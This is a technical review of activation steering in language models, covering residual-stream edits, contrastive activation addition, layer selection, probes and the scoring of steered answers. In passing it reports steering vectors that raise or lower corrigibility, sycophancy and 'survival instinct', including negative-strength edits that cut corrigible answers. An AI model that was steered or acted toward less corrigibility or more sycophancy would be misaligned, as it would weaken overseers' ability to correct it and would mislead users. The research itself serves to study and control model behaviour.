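# Activation steering in language models: the choices that define an intervention and their measured effects

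## What activation steering changes inside a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of parameters that determine how it transforms an input. When the network runs on a text, it computes intermediate results called activations, which differ from one text to the next. Steering alters some of these activations partway through the computation, and the rest of the network computes its results from the altered values. The weights don't change, so removing the edit restores the original model.

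Other methods control a model at different points. Prompting changes the input text. Fine-tuning trains the weights further, which affects every later run. Methods that act on the output probabilities leave the internal computation unchanged and reweight the candidates for the next word at the end. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's behaviour to a path across a landscape, in which fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the starting point and steering deflects the path along the way.

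### From text to the next token

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and assigns each token a number from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each number into a vector, and the model adds information about the token's position. The vector has 768 entries in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and 1,600 in the larger GPT-2-XL.

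This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a term that steering papers usually credit to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). The model passes the stream through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the activation h at layer 13 is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added up to that point.

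Two kinds of component make these contributions. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block works on each token separately. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write the attention half of a layer as

x(l+1) = x(l) + Σ Q · Att(P · x(l)),

where the sum runs over the layer's heads. For each head, the matrix P maps the stream vector into a much smaller space, Att mixes in information from other tokens, and Q maps the result back to full width. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, a sampling rule picks a token, and the model appends it to the text and starts again.

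The residual stream is an appealing place to intervene largely because it is additive. A vector added at one layer remains in the running sum at every later layer, unless those layers cancel it.

### Why an edit to the prompt outlives the prompt

A language model processes all the prompt's tokens in one parallel pass, called the prefill phase, and then generates its answer one token per pass.

Attention connects the two phases. At every layer, each head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it passes on. *Moment-KV* (2026) gives the formula softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the current query, K and V are the stacked keys and values, and d is the dimension of the vectors. Tokens never attend to later tokens, so existing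 keys and values stay the same as the text grows, and the model stores them in a key-value cache. After a prompt of M tokens and an answer of T tokens, each layer's cache holds M + T entries.

Suppose someone edits one prompt token's activation at the output of layer 10 and makes no other edits. From layer 11 upwards, the model computes that token's keys and values from the edited vector and stores them. Every token of the answer then attends to these stored vectors. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes the effect as spreading vertically through the later layers and horizontally into future tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) adds that once an edit has changed which token is generated, that token becomes part of the context for everything after it. Steering at each generated token adds a new edit at every step, while the effects of earlier edits continue to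 spread in these ways.

Adding a vector at a single timestep can steer a whole sentence, as an early experiment on GPT-2 showed. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for vectors that would make the model produce a given sentence. They scored the output with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a maximum of 100. Adding the vector after the attention step in layer 6 gave a score of 100 when done at every timestep and 99.80 when done only at the first. Each vector was optimised separately for one sentence, so the effect of a vector for a general trait such as honesty may not last as well.

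### The difference-in-means recipe

The simplest complete method uses a few hundred examples and subtraction. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) starts with multiple-choice questions about a behaviour. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" as answer A and "no" as answer B. The researchers turn this question into a contrastive pair, two prompts that are identical except that one ends in "A" and the other in "B". Here "A" matches the target behaviour, corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself), and "B" matches its opposite.

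The researchers run the model on both prompts, record the residual-stream activation at the answer letter in one chosen layer, and subtract. Averaging over all pairs gives the steering vector:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(positive) − h(negative)].

Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's removes whatever the two prompts share. It doesn't remove the effect of the answer letters, because "A" and "B" produce different activations regardless of the question. The matching answer therefore needs to be A about as often as B, so that the letter's effect averages out.

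Steering is then a single replacement in the same layer, on new prompts:

h ← h + αv.

If the activation is h = (1, 3), the steering vector is v = (2, −1) and α = 2, the new activation h + αv is (5, 1). A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. When researchers added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, the model endorsed a user's proposal to eat nothing but dessert with α = 2 and advised against it with α = −2.

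Steering changed corrigibility more than sycophancy. On 50 held-out questions per behaviour, the 13B model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. For sycophancy the corresponding figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, which it was meant to raise.

The method is called contrastive activation addition. The paper's conference version lists its first author under another surname, as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), and later work cites it both ways. The method does not strictly need pairs. If each positive example has one negative partner, subtracting the mean of all negative activations from the mean of all positive ones gives the same v as averaging the pairwise differences. Some researchers also rescale v to length one before they use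 it, so α = 2 can mean edits of very different size in different papers.

### The assumption behind the recipe

Adding one fixed vector to every activation makes sense only if the behaviour corresponds to roughly the same direction in all of them. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes a feature, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as a direction in activation space, and the feature's intensity as the distance along it. The idea goes back to word vectors, where researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

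Take a unit vector f for the feature and split any activation h into a part along f and a part perpendicular to it: h = h⊥ + cf, where c is the dot product of h and f. Adding αf raises c by α and leaves h⊥ unchanged. If the hypothesis is right and the other features' directions are perpendicular to f, this turns up only that one feature. Often the directions are not perpendicular. If a second feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with f, adding 10f also moves the activation by 3 along that direction. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) connects this to superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Such features cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so some spillover is to be expected.

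Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, separates a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. The weak form has decent support. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads in LLaMA-7B, and the best one told true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When they trained a second classifier on the same head and forced it to use a perpendicular direction, it still beat chance, so that head, at least, represents truth along more than one direction.

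A direction can classify a behaviour accurately without playing any part in producing it, because the two may only be correlated. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) caution in *Representation Engineering* that what works for reading a concept from activations may not work for controlling it. Researchers can test whether a direction affects the behaviour by steering with it.

Braun judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers. One counterexample, from small recurrent networks, has an "onion-like" structure, in which moving outwards along a direction leads to a different class of thing rather than more of the same. Ostermann and colleagues reply that steering doesn't need the strong form, only enough approximate linearity for an addition to have a predictable effect. That seems right, but it makes linearity a matter of degree that has to be checked for each behaviour. Braun's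 experiments on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat fit this reading, since steering was more reliable where the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions and where positive and negative activations lay further apart along v.

### One form for many methods

Contrastive activation addition settles six things, and other methods settle the same six differently. A single expression covers them:

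h ← h + g · (F(h; v, α) − h), at a chosen site and for chosen tokens.

The operation F takes the current activation and returns a new one. The gate g expresses the condition by setting how much of the edit to apply, from none at g = 0 to all of it at g = 1. For contrastive activation addition, F(h; v, α) = h + αv and g is always 1, which gives the earlier formula.

| Choice | What it settles | In contrastive activation addition |
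|---|---|---|
| Site | The layer and component to edit | Residual stream at one layer (13 in the 7B model) |
| Direction v | Where to move the activation | Difference in means over contrastive pairs |
| Operation F | The mathematical form of the edit | Addition |
| Strength α | The size of the edit | One fixed multiplier, such as 2 or −2 |
| Token positions | Which tokens to edit | Every token after the user's prompt |
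| Condition g | Which inputs or activations call for steering | None: the edit applies to every input |

Changing one row gives a different method. Zou and colleagues also use the operation h − (h·v/‖v‖²)v, which removes the component of h along v instead of increasing it, as addition would. More elaborate methods replace v with a matrix or a small network, or make v depend on the input.

The early papers differ along these lines. The Plug and Play Language Model, a forerunner from 2020, used a separate classifier to shift activations towards a desired attribute. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues did without the classifier and found their vectors by gradient descent on a frozen GPT-2, one vector per sentence. In June 2023 Li and colleagues edited selected attention heads instead of the residual stream. They raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%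 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two months later, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", could produce a usable vector without optimisation. In October Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering, a broader programme that combined reading concepts from activations with controlling them. In December, contrastive activation addition replaced Turner and colleagues' single pair with hundreds to average out the noise.

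*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and divides the work into three steps: identifying how a model represents a concept, operationalising that representation as a mathematical object, and using the object to control the model. Identification may start from inputs that differ in the concept, from outputs that score well on it, or from features that an algorithm has learned without labels. The mathematical object is a vector if the concept is a direction, or a matrix if the concept looks more like a cloud of points. The first two steps determine v, and the control step covers the other five rows of the table.

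Their survey also covers methods that change weights, and some weight changes are equivalent to steering. A feed-forward block ends by adding a constant vector, its bias, so adding a fixed v to the block's output at every token is the same computation as changing that bias. In practice, steering differs because one can switch it off, rescale it or limit it to certain tokens from one request to the next.

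### How researchers score a steered answer

A steered model can fail in opposite ways: the behaviour may not appear, or it may swamp everything else. The usual score tries to catch both. It comes from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, on which prompting beat every steering method they tried. The researchers steer a model towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it answers ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with it. A second language model then acts as judge and gives each response three marks of 0, 1 or 2:

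- concept expression C, for how clearly the concept appears
- instruction relevance I, for how directly the response addresses the instruction
- fluency F, for how well it reads

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, write as

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

A response with marks of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any mark is zero, the overall score is defined as zero. This fits the formula, because as a mark approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the score approaches zero. Marks of 2, 0 and 2 therefore give 0, where the ordinary average would be 1.33. A single response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

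Researchers compute this score for each response and then average the scores. Suppose half of a method's responses ignore the instruction (2, 0, 2) and the other half ignore the concept (0, 2, 2). Each response scores 0, so the method's score is 0, whereas averaging the marks first would give 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. However, a score of 0 doesn't distinguish an edit too weak to have any effect from one strong enough to produce gibberish.

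Scores also depend on who chose the steering strength and what data they used. Wu and colleagues sample ten instructions per concept, choose the best strength on half of them and report the score on the other half. When testing how well steering transfers to other languages, Yang and colleagues choose one strength per method on the full set of English prompts, which they acknowledge may be somewhat optimistic.

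A wrong answer can still earn a 2 for relevance if it addresses the question, and none of the three marks would show whether a model had become worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a dangerous request. Yang and colleagues measure such side effects separately, with tests of knowledge, mathematics, refusal and social bias, and compare each result with the unsteered model's on the same prompts.

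## Which layer and which component to change

Contrastive activation addition edits the residual stream at one layer. Other methods edit a narrower component, such as the output of one attention head, or one that affects the stream only indirectly, such as the keys stored for a prompt. The choice of component determines which computations an edit can change directly. Editing at a later layer leaves less of the network to run after the edit.

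### What an edit can reach

Within a layer, attention runs first and the feed-forward block second. If h is the stream at the start of the layer, then, leaving out normalisation,

g = h + attention(h)

h′ = g + feed-forward(g).

Changing h′ affects the next layer's queries, keys, values and feed-forward output. Changing a head's output takes effect slightly earlier, at g, so the feed-forward block of the same layer also responds. But in Llama 2 7B a head outputs only 128 numbers, so changing one head can move the 4,096-dimensional stream along at most 128 independent directions.

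Adding a fixed vector v to the feed-forward output is the same as adding it to the stream after the layer, because g + (feed-forward(g) + v) = h′ + v. The two sites differ only when the edit depends on the activation, such as when a method rescales the activation or multiplies it by a matrix.

| Site | Numbers per token in Llama 2 7B | What the edit changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | 4,096 | Every component of the next layer |
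| Feed-forward output | 4,096 | The stream after the same layer |
| One head's output | 128 | The stream before the same layer's feed-forward block |
| One coordinate of a head's output | 1 | The stream, along one fixed direction |
| One head's query | 128 | How that head divides its attention among tokens |
| One head's stored key and value | 128 each | What later tokens receive from this token |

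### Inference-time intervention and the choice of heads

In 2023 Li and colleagues chose which heads of LLaMA-7B to steer by using a classifier, or probe, for each head that separates true answers from false ones. Each probe computes sigmoid(θ·x), where x is the head's output at the last token of a question and answer. The researchers took 5,918 such pairs from the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, trained the probes on four fifths of them, and checked accuracy on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than guessing.

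The researchers kept the 48 most accurate of the model's 1,024 heads and, at every generated token, replaced each one's output with

x + ασθ.

Here θ is a truthful direction for that head and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. At the chosen strength of α = 15, the intervention shifts each selected head's activations by 15σ along θ.

Shifting only selected attention heads worked better than shifting all of them. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment". Unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 30.5%. With each method at its best strength, shifting all heads raised the score to 35.4%, and shifting only the selected heads raised it to 42.3%. A third variant edited individual coordinates from any head, choosing those with the largest weights in a single probe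 trained on all heads. It gave the most truthful answers (55.3%, against 45.1% for selected heads) but scored 39.2% overall. It also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising the loss from 2.16 without steering to 4.01, compared with 2.41 for selected heads.

### Single coordinates

That variant edited about 6,000 coordinates. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, edit at most 100, and report better results than with whole heads or whole layers. Their method, AUSteer, starts from a way of writing out matrix multiplication. If x is the vector that enters a weight matrix W, the output is

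Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where Wᵢ is the i-th column of W. Changing the coordinate xᵢ therefore adds more or less of one fixed vector to the output, and different columns favour different next words.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the researchers edited coordinates one at a time in a head at layer 27 of Llama 2 7B Chat. Accuracy was 70.52% without steering, 71.56% with inference-time intervention and 74.53% with an edit to coordinate 84 alone. Editing other coordinates in the same head lowered accuracy. Part of the lead from editing coordinate 84 may come from picking the best of 32 coordinates after seeing the results.

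AUSteer picks coordinates by counting how often each one is higher on the positive example of a contrastive pair than on the negative one, and how often it is lower. A coordinate scores 0.9 if it is higher in 90 of 100 pairs or lower in 90 of 100. The method scales it up in the first case and down in the second. Counting ignores magnitude, which is useful because activations tend to grow with depth, so a rule based on size would favour late layers. The edit multiplies each chosen coordinate by 1 + γ, where γ is proportional to the score.

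Feng and colleagues measured Gemma2-9B-it's average accuracy over five benchmarks of commonsense reasoning and arithmetic. It was 78.21 without steering, 81.17 with inference-time intervention and 83.96 with AUSteer on feed-forward coordinates. Random coordinates gave 79.08, so most of the gain depends on which coordinates the method picks. AUSteer's counting rule matters less, since picking coordinates by the size of the activation difference gave 83.12. Adding a fixed amount to each of AUSteer's coordinates, as inference-time intervention does, lowered the average to 82.05. About two thirds of AUSteer's lead over inference-time intervention therefore seems to come from scaling the activations, and the rest from editing single coordinates. The best component varied by model, with feed-forward coordinates doing better on Gemma2-9B-it and Llama 2 7B Chat, and head coordinates doing better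 on Qwen3-8B.

### Queries, keys and values

An edit to a head's query acts only through how that head divides its attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, derive the effect of adding λr to a query q. The score for token j becomes

q·kⱼ/√d + λ r·kⱼ/√d,

where kⱼ is the token's key. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores, so the edit matters only through differences between keys. If two tokens start with equal scores and the edit raises one of them by 1, their shares go from 50% each to 73% and 27%.

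This shift in attention produces the steering but also does damage. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Query steering moved attention from these tokens to less informative ones, and moved more of it at higher strengths. Preventing all such movement also removed most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues instead removed only the part of r that draws attention away from the important tokens, and only in the heads most prone to the problem. This cut the loss on reasoning and retrieval tasks by a factor of 5 to 7 and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

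Other methods highlight part of a prompt by overwriting the attention weights. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that this can slow generation considerably because it is incompatible with fast attention software such as FlashAttention.

Interventions can also edit stored keys and values. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* adds difference-in-means vectors to the keys and values of one prompt token, once, at every layer. When vectors are added to the residual stream at every layer, their effects tend to compound, since each layer processes the changes made below it. Stored keys and values don't pass through later layers, so the edits can't compound directly. New tokens still carry the effect to later layers through their own activations, so some compounding probably remains. The paper uses the method to make small models reason step by step. It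 beat activation steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but in only 3 of 6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

*Knowledge Packs* (2026) switched to editing values alone after editing keys cut coherence to 27% at a strength of 1. Editing keys may do more damage because keys, unlike values, include a rotation that encodes each token's position. Cache steering may avoid this problem because it changes the keys of only one token, at a separately tuned strength.

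### Experts

Many large models use a mixture of experts, which replaces each feed-forward block with a set of smaller blocks called experts. For each token, a router scores all the experts, and only the k with the highest scores run. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, runs 4 of 128 experts in each layer. The router's scores are activations too, so researchers can steer them.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, look for experts that the router picks more often in one kind of prompt than in another. To make models more faithful to a document, they compared questions that came with a Wikipedia passage and the same questions without it. If the router picks an expert for 30% of the question's tokens when the passage is there and for 10% when it isn't, the difference is 0.2. The researchers activate the experts with the largest positive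 differences and deactivate those with the most negative ones. They convert the router's scores to log-probabilities s and set

s ← max(s) + ε to activate an expert, or s ← min(s) − ε to deactivate it,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

The modification can be large, although Fayyaz and colleagues call it minimal. Suppose k = 2 and four experts have scores of −0.5, −1.6, −2.0 and −3.0. Activating the fourth expert raises its score to −0.49, so it runs alongside the first with half the total weight and the second drops out. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) notes that activation is a bigger intervention than deactivation, and tries a softer rule that adds or subtracts a multiple of the scores' standard deviation. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) points out that the original rule works only if it activates no more than k experts in a layer and leaves at least k available.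 The rule also has no effect on shared experts, which run for every token.

In the MQuAKE test, the document contains a false statement, and the faithful answer is the one that agrees with that statement. Steering raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on this test from 81% to 97% and left its accuracy on ordinary reading questions at 95%. Steering lowered the MQuAKE score of OLMoE, a smaller model, from 97% to 94%, but improved its scores on three of the other four faithfulness tests.

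### Why the middle layers, and what a sweep costs

Steering usually works best in the middle of the network. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards conscientiousness one layer at a time. Steering early layers had almost no effect, steering layer 15 improved the score, and steering some other layers lowered it below the unsteered model's. In *Knowledge Packs*, editing values in only the middle third of the layers (12 of 36) had the full effect of editing them in every layer. This is probably because early layers haven't yet computed the concept, while a late edit leaves few layers to turn the change into different words. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) similarly restricts its router edits to layers 10 to 39, to avoid disrupting language-specific understanding in earlier layers and language-specific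 generation in later ones.

Limiting the search to the middle layers still leaves a dozen or more candidates, and the best layer differs between behaviours and models. The standard solution is to try them all. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested 22 layers at five strengths each, a total of 110 runs for one behaviour in one model. With 32 validation prompts per run, a judge has to mark 3,520 answers. Testing combinations of layers takes far more runs, because a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers.

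### Ranking layers by d′

The activations used to compute a steering vector can also help in choosing where to apply it. Recording them at every layer takes little memory. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, calculate that storing one activation per layer for each of 1,500 tokens takes about 2 gigabytes in an 80-layer model.

Braun's discriminability index, d′, measures how cleanly the positive and negative activations separate along the difference-in-means vector v. Let μ be the point halfway between the two group means. The position of an activation a on the line through the means is

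κ = 2(a − μ)·v / ‖v‖².

At the positive mean, a − μ equals v/2, so κ = 1. At the negative mean, κ = −1. The index divides the distance between the means by the typical spread within a group:

d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var κ⁺ + var κ⁻)).

The means are always 2 apart on this scale, so d′ depends only on the spread. With a spread of 0.65, d′ is 2/0.65, or about 3.1. If both groups follow bell curves, a cut-off at the midpoint would sort about 94% of activations correctly. With a spread of 2, d′ is 1 and the same cut-off would sort about 69% correctly.

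Braun compared behaviours at a fixed layer, whereas Hundia and colleagues used d′ to choose the layer, in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. They tested five behaviours: sycophancy, survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards, hallucination and corrigibility. Steering only the three layers with the highest d′ cut the 110 runs to 15, from which they kept the best on validation data. They then calculated how much of the full sweep's gain this recovered:

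(selected − unsteered) / (best − unsteered).

| Setting | Median recovered, top layer (5 runs) | Median recovered, top three layers (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Open generation, vector from the mean over response tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Open generation, vector from the last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Open generation, vector from the last response token | 33% | 90% |

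Choosing layers by d′ worked less well in some cases, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in multiple choice, the top three layers by d′ raised Llama's score from 0.36 to 0.66, while the full sweep raised it to 0.80, so d′ recovered only 68% of the gain. The sweep began at layer 10, so the experiment didn't test whether d′ would rule out the earliest layers.

The same geometry is much less useful for single inputs. Hundia and colleagues measured how well the sign of κ for a steered answer matched whether that answer showed the behaviour, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. In multiple choice, the correlation ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 for the three behaviours with high d′, but only from −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. In open generation, it varied widely across behaviours, models and ways of building the vector, so the sign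 of κ was not a reliable way to identify which answers steering had changed as intended.

Nguyen and colleagues got worse results from separability, even for choosing layers. They ranked layers by the share of the total variation along v that lies between the two groups. For groups of equal size this share is d′²/(d′² + 4), so it gives the same ranking as d′ on the same activations. When they steered one layer, this rule did worse than random choice in three of five models. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering the chosen layer gave the target answer an average probability of 61.12%, compared with 63.88% for random choice and 64.26% without steering.

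Differences in set-up could account for this. Nguyen and colleagues recorded activations at the final prompt token and fixed α at 1, whereas Hundia and colleagues used the answer token in multiple choice and tuned the strength on validation data. It seems sensible to use d′ to narrow the sweep to a few layers and then test those. Nguyen and colleagues propose an alternative, TopoSteer, which favours layers where the differences from individual pairs are widely scattered. It beat random choice in all five models, by 0.1 to 3.4 points.

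### One layer or several

Steering at a second layer can help considerably or do harm. When Nguyen and colleagues went from one TopoSteer layer to two, the probability of the target answer rose from 72.79% to 81.38% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model but fell from 64.86% to 60.90% in Qwen2.5-3B. Each layer received its vector at full strength, so adding the second also made the total edit larger. Some methods use feedback to adjust the strength from layer to layer, partly because of this build-up. Recomputing the vectors and layer scores after each edit gave lower results in four of the five models, with two layers and with three, even though the first edit changes the activations from which the second vector was computed.

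*First-Order Steering* (2026) similarly reports that steering all layers helped some models more than others. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) steers a layer only if that layer's vector can classify the data that produced it with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.7.

The best layer can also vary between inputs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with α. Compared with using one fixed layer, picking the best layer for each input made the slope 55% steeper on average in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% steeper in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers found each input's best layer by trying every layer on that input. For practical use, they trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt, and this also beat a fixed layer. *Deployable Per-Instance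 Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this by also predicting how many layers to steer.

### The site that best imitates fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, choose a site by asking which edit could reproduce the activations of a fine-tuned model. A feed-forward block computes hidden features m from its input and then multiplies them by a matrix W. For small changes, steering the block's input changes its output by W·Δm, whereas fine-tuning the block changes it by

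W·Δm + ΔW·m.

An edit after the block can supply the second term, which an edit before the block can't do in general because its effect still passes through the old W. An edit to the stream after the whole layer can also depend on the attention output and the incoming stream. In a small Llama model, the feed-forward output had only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the layer's full output.

To test this site, the researchers trained edits of the form h + W₂W₁h at every layer, where W₁ and W₂ are narrow matrices. Average accuracy on six benchmarks came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04% as many trained parameters. A single trained vector per layer left Llama-3.1-8B 1.7 points behind fine-tuning. LoFiT, which trains edits to selected attention heads, was 9.2 points behind. Much of LoFiT's deficit came from WinoGrande, a test with two options per question. LoFiT scored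 48.7% on it, about the level of guessing, while the single vectors scored 86.6%.

LoFiT edits selected heads and Adila and colleagues' new method edits every layer, so comparing them doesn't fully separate the effect of the site from that of steering every layer, as the researchers acknowledge. Their comparison with ReFT, an earlier method that trains low-rank edits, is more controlled because ReFT also edits the residual stream and they applied it at every layer with the same number of trained parameters. ReFT still trailed fine-tuning by between 2.8 and 10.9 points on average, probably because of the form of its edit.

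## How the steering direction is obtained

Researchers can compute the steering vector v from recorded activations, take it from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, train it until the steered model writes the desired answers, or have a second network produce it from a text description. Computing v from activations requires labelled examples but little or no training. A second network can produce a vector for a new behaviour without examples of it, but only because the network has already trained on thousands of other behaviours.

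### Means, principal components and probe weights

Contrastive activation addition uses the difference in means between positive and negative examples. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead finds the unit vector u along which a set of vectors varies most. Some researchers apply it to the positive examples alone, others to the differences between positive and negative examples. If topic or length varies more than the behaviour does, u will mainly capture topic or length. The variance is the same along u and −u, so researchers have to check which of the two strengthens the behaviour.

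Standard PCA first subtracts the mean from the data. In PCA on differences, that mean is the difference-in-means vector, so the resulting component is the direction in which the pairs differ most from one another. This direction can still steer well, presumably when the pairs differ mainly in how strongly they show the behaviour. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found it the strongest of the five constructions they compared.

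A third option is to train a linear probe on the positive and negative examples and steer along its weights w. Yang and colleagues compared these methods in SteerScope, their evaluation suite. They used 144 labelled examples per concept and added each vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Difference in means raised the overall score by 0.35, probe weights by 0.21, PCA on differences by 0.11 and PCA on positive examples by 0.10. PCA may have done better for Ye and colleagues because they searched over layers and tried several ways of reading the activations.

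It may seem odd that a probe, which training has optimised to tell the two groups apart, steers less well than a subtraction. A small example shows how this can happen. Let each activation have two coordinates:

x₁ = s + n + e

x₂ = n,

where s is 1 in positive examples and −1 in negative ones, and n and e are independent noise with variance 1. The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0). The second coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, but it is useful to a classifier because it reveals how much of x₁ is due to n. The best score is x₁ − x₂ = s + e, with weights (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the difference in means. With these weights d′ rises from 1.41 to 2, and a cut-off at the midpoint sorts 84% of activations correctly instead of 76%.

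The second weight makes the probe's direction less suitable for steering. Adding (2, 0) takes the average negative example to the average positive one. Moving the same distance in x₁ along the probe's weights requires adding (2, −2), which also pushes x₂ two standard deviations from its mean in either group. The later layers then receive an activation unlike those either kind of text normally produces.

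In general, if Δμ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance within the groups, the direction that separates them best is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ,

and it coincides with Δμ only in special cases, such as when the noise is equally large in every direction and uncorrelated. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested a whole range of directions between the two by computing

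w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

A small λ gives a direction close to the best separator, and a large λ gives the difference in means. The experiments covered three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment. All directions were compared at the same side effect, measured as the change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences, so that none would appear to steer better merely because it disturbed the model more. For every model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference in means than the direction that classified best. A sweep over ten layers gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

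The difference in means wasn't always the best direction. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly, though the advantage shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. Their formula describes an idealised probe, and a classifier trained on fewer examples than dimensions may learn a somewhat different w.

The choice between a logistic-regression probe and the difference in means often matters little. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between the two directions, averaged over layers. For compassion it was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, and for honesty it was 0.94 and 0.80, respectively. The lowest value was for the case where the two groups overlapped most. The paper suggests that a probe may be preferable in such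 cases because it still finds the most discriminative direction. Sadeghi and Becker's results make that doubtful, since a direction that classifies more accurately can steer less effectively.

### Which activations to read

All these constructions use recorded activations, so researchers must first choose which tokens to record them from. Common choices are the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, the last token of a response, and the mean over a whole response. Ye and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by varying only the source of the activations.

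They used Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 20 targets in four families. Eleven targets were things to mention, such as cats or coffee, and seven were styles, such as anger or heavy use of emojis. The other two were refusing to answer and giving readable nonsense. A judge model counted a response as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable. For each source, the researchers built vectors by four or five methods, tried a grid of layers and strengths, and kept the best result for each method. The average success rates were:

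| Text from which the model's activations came | Last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

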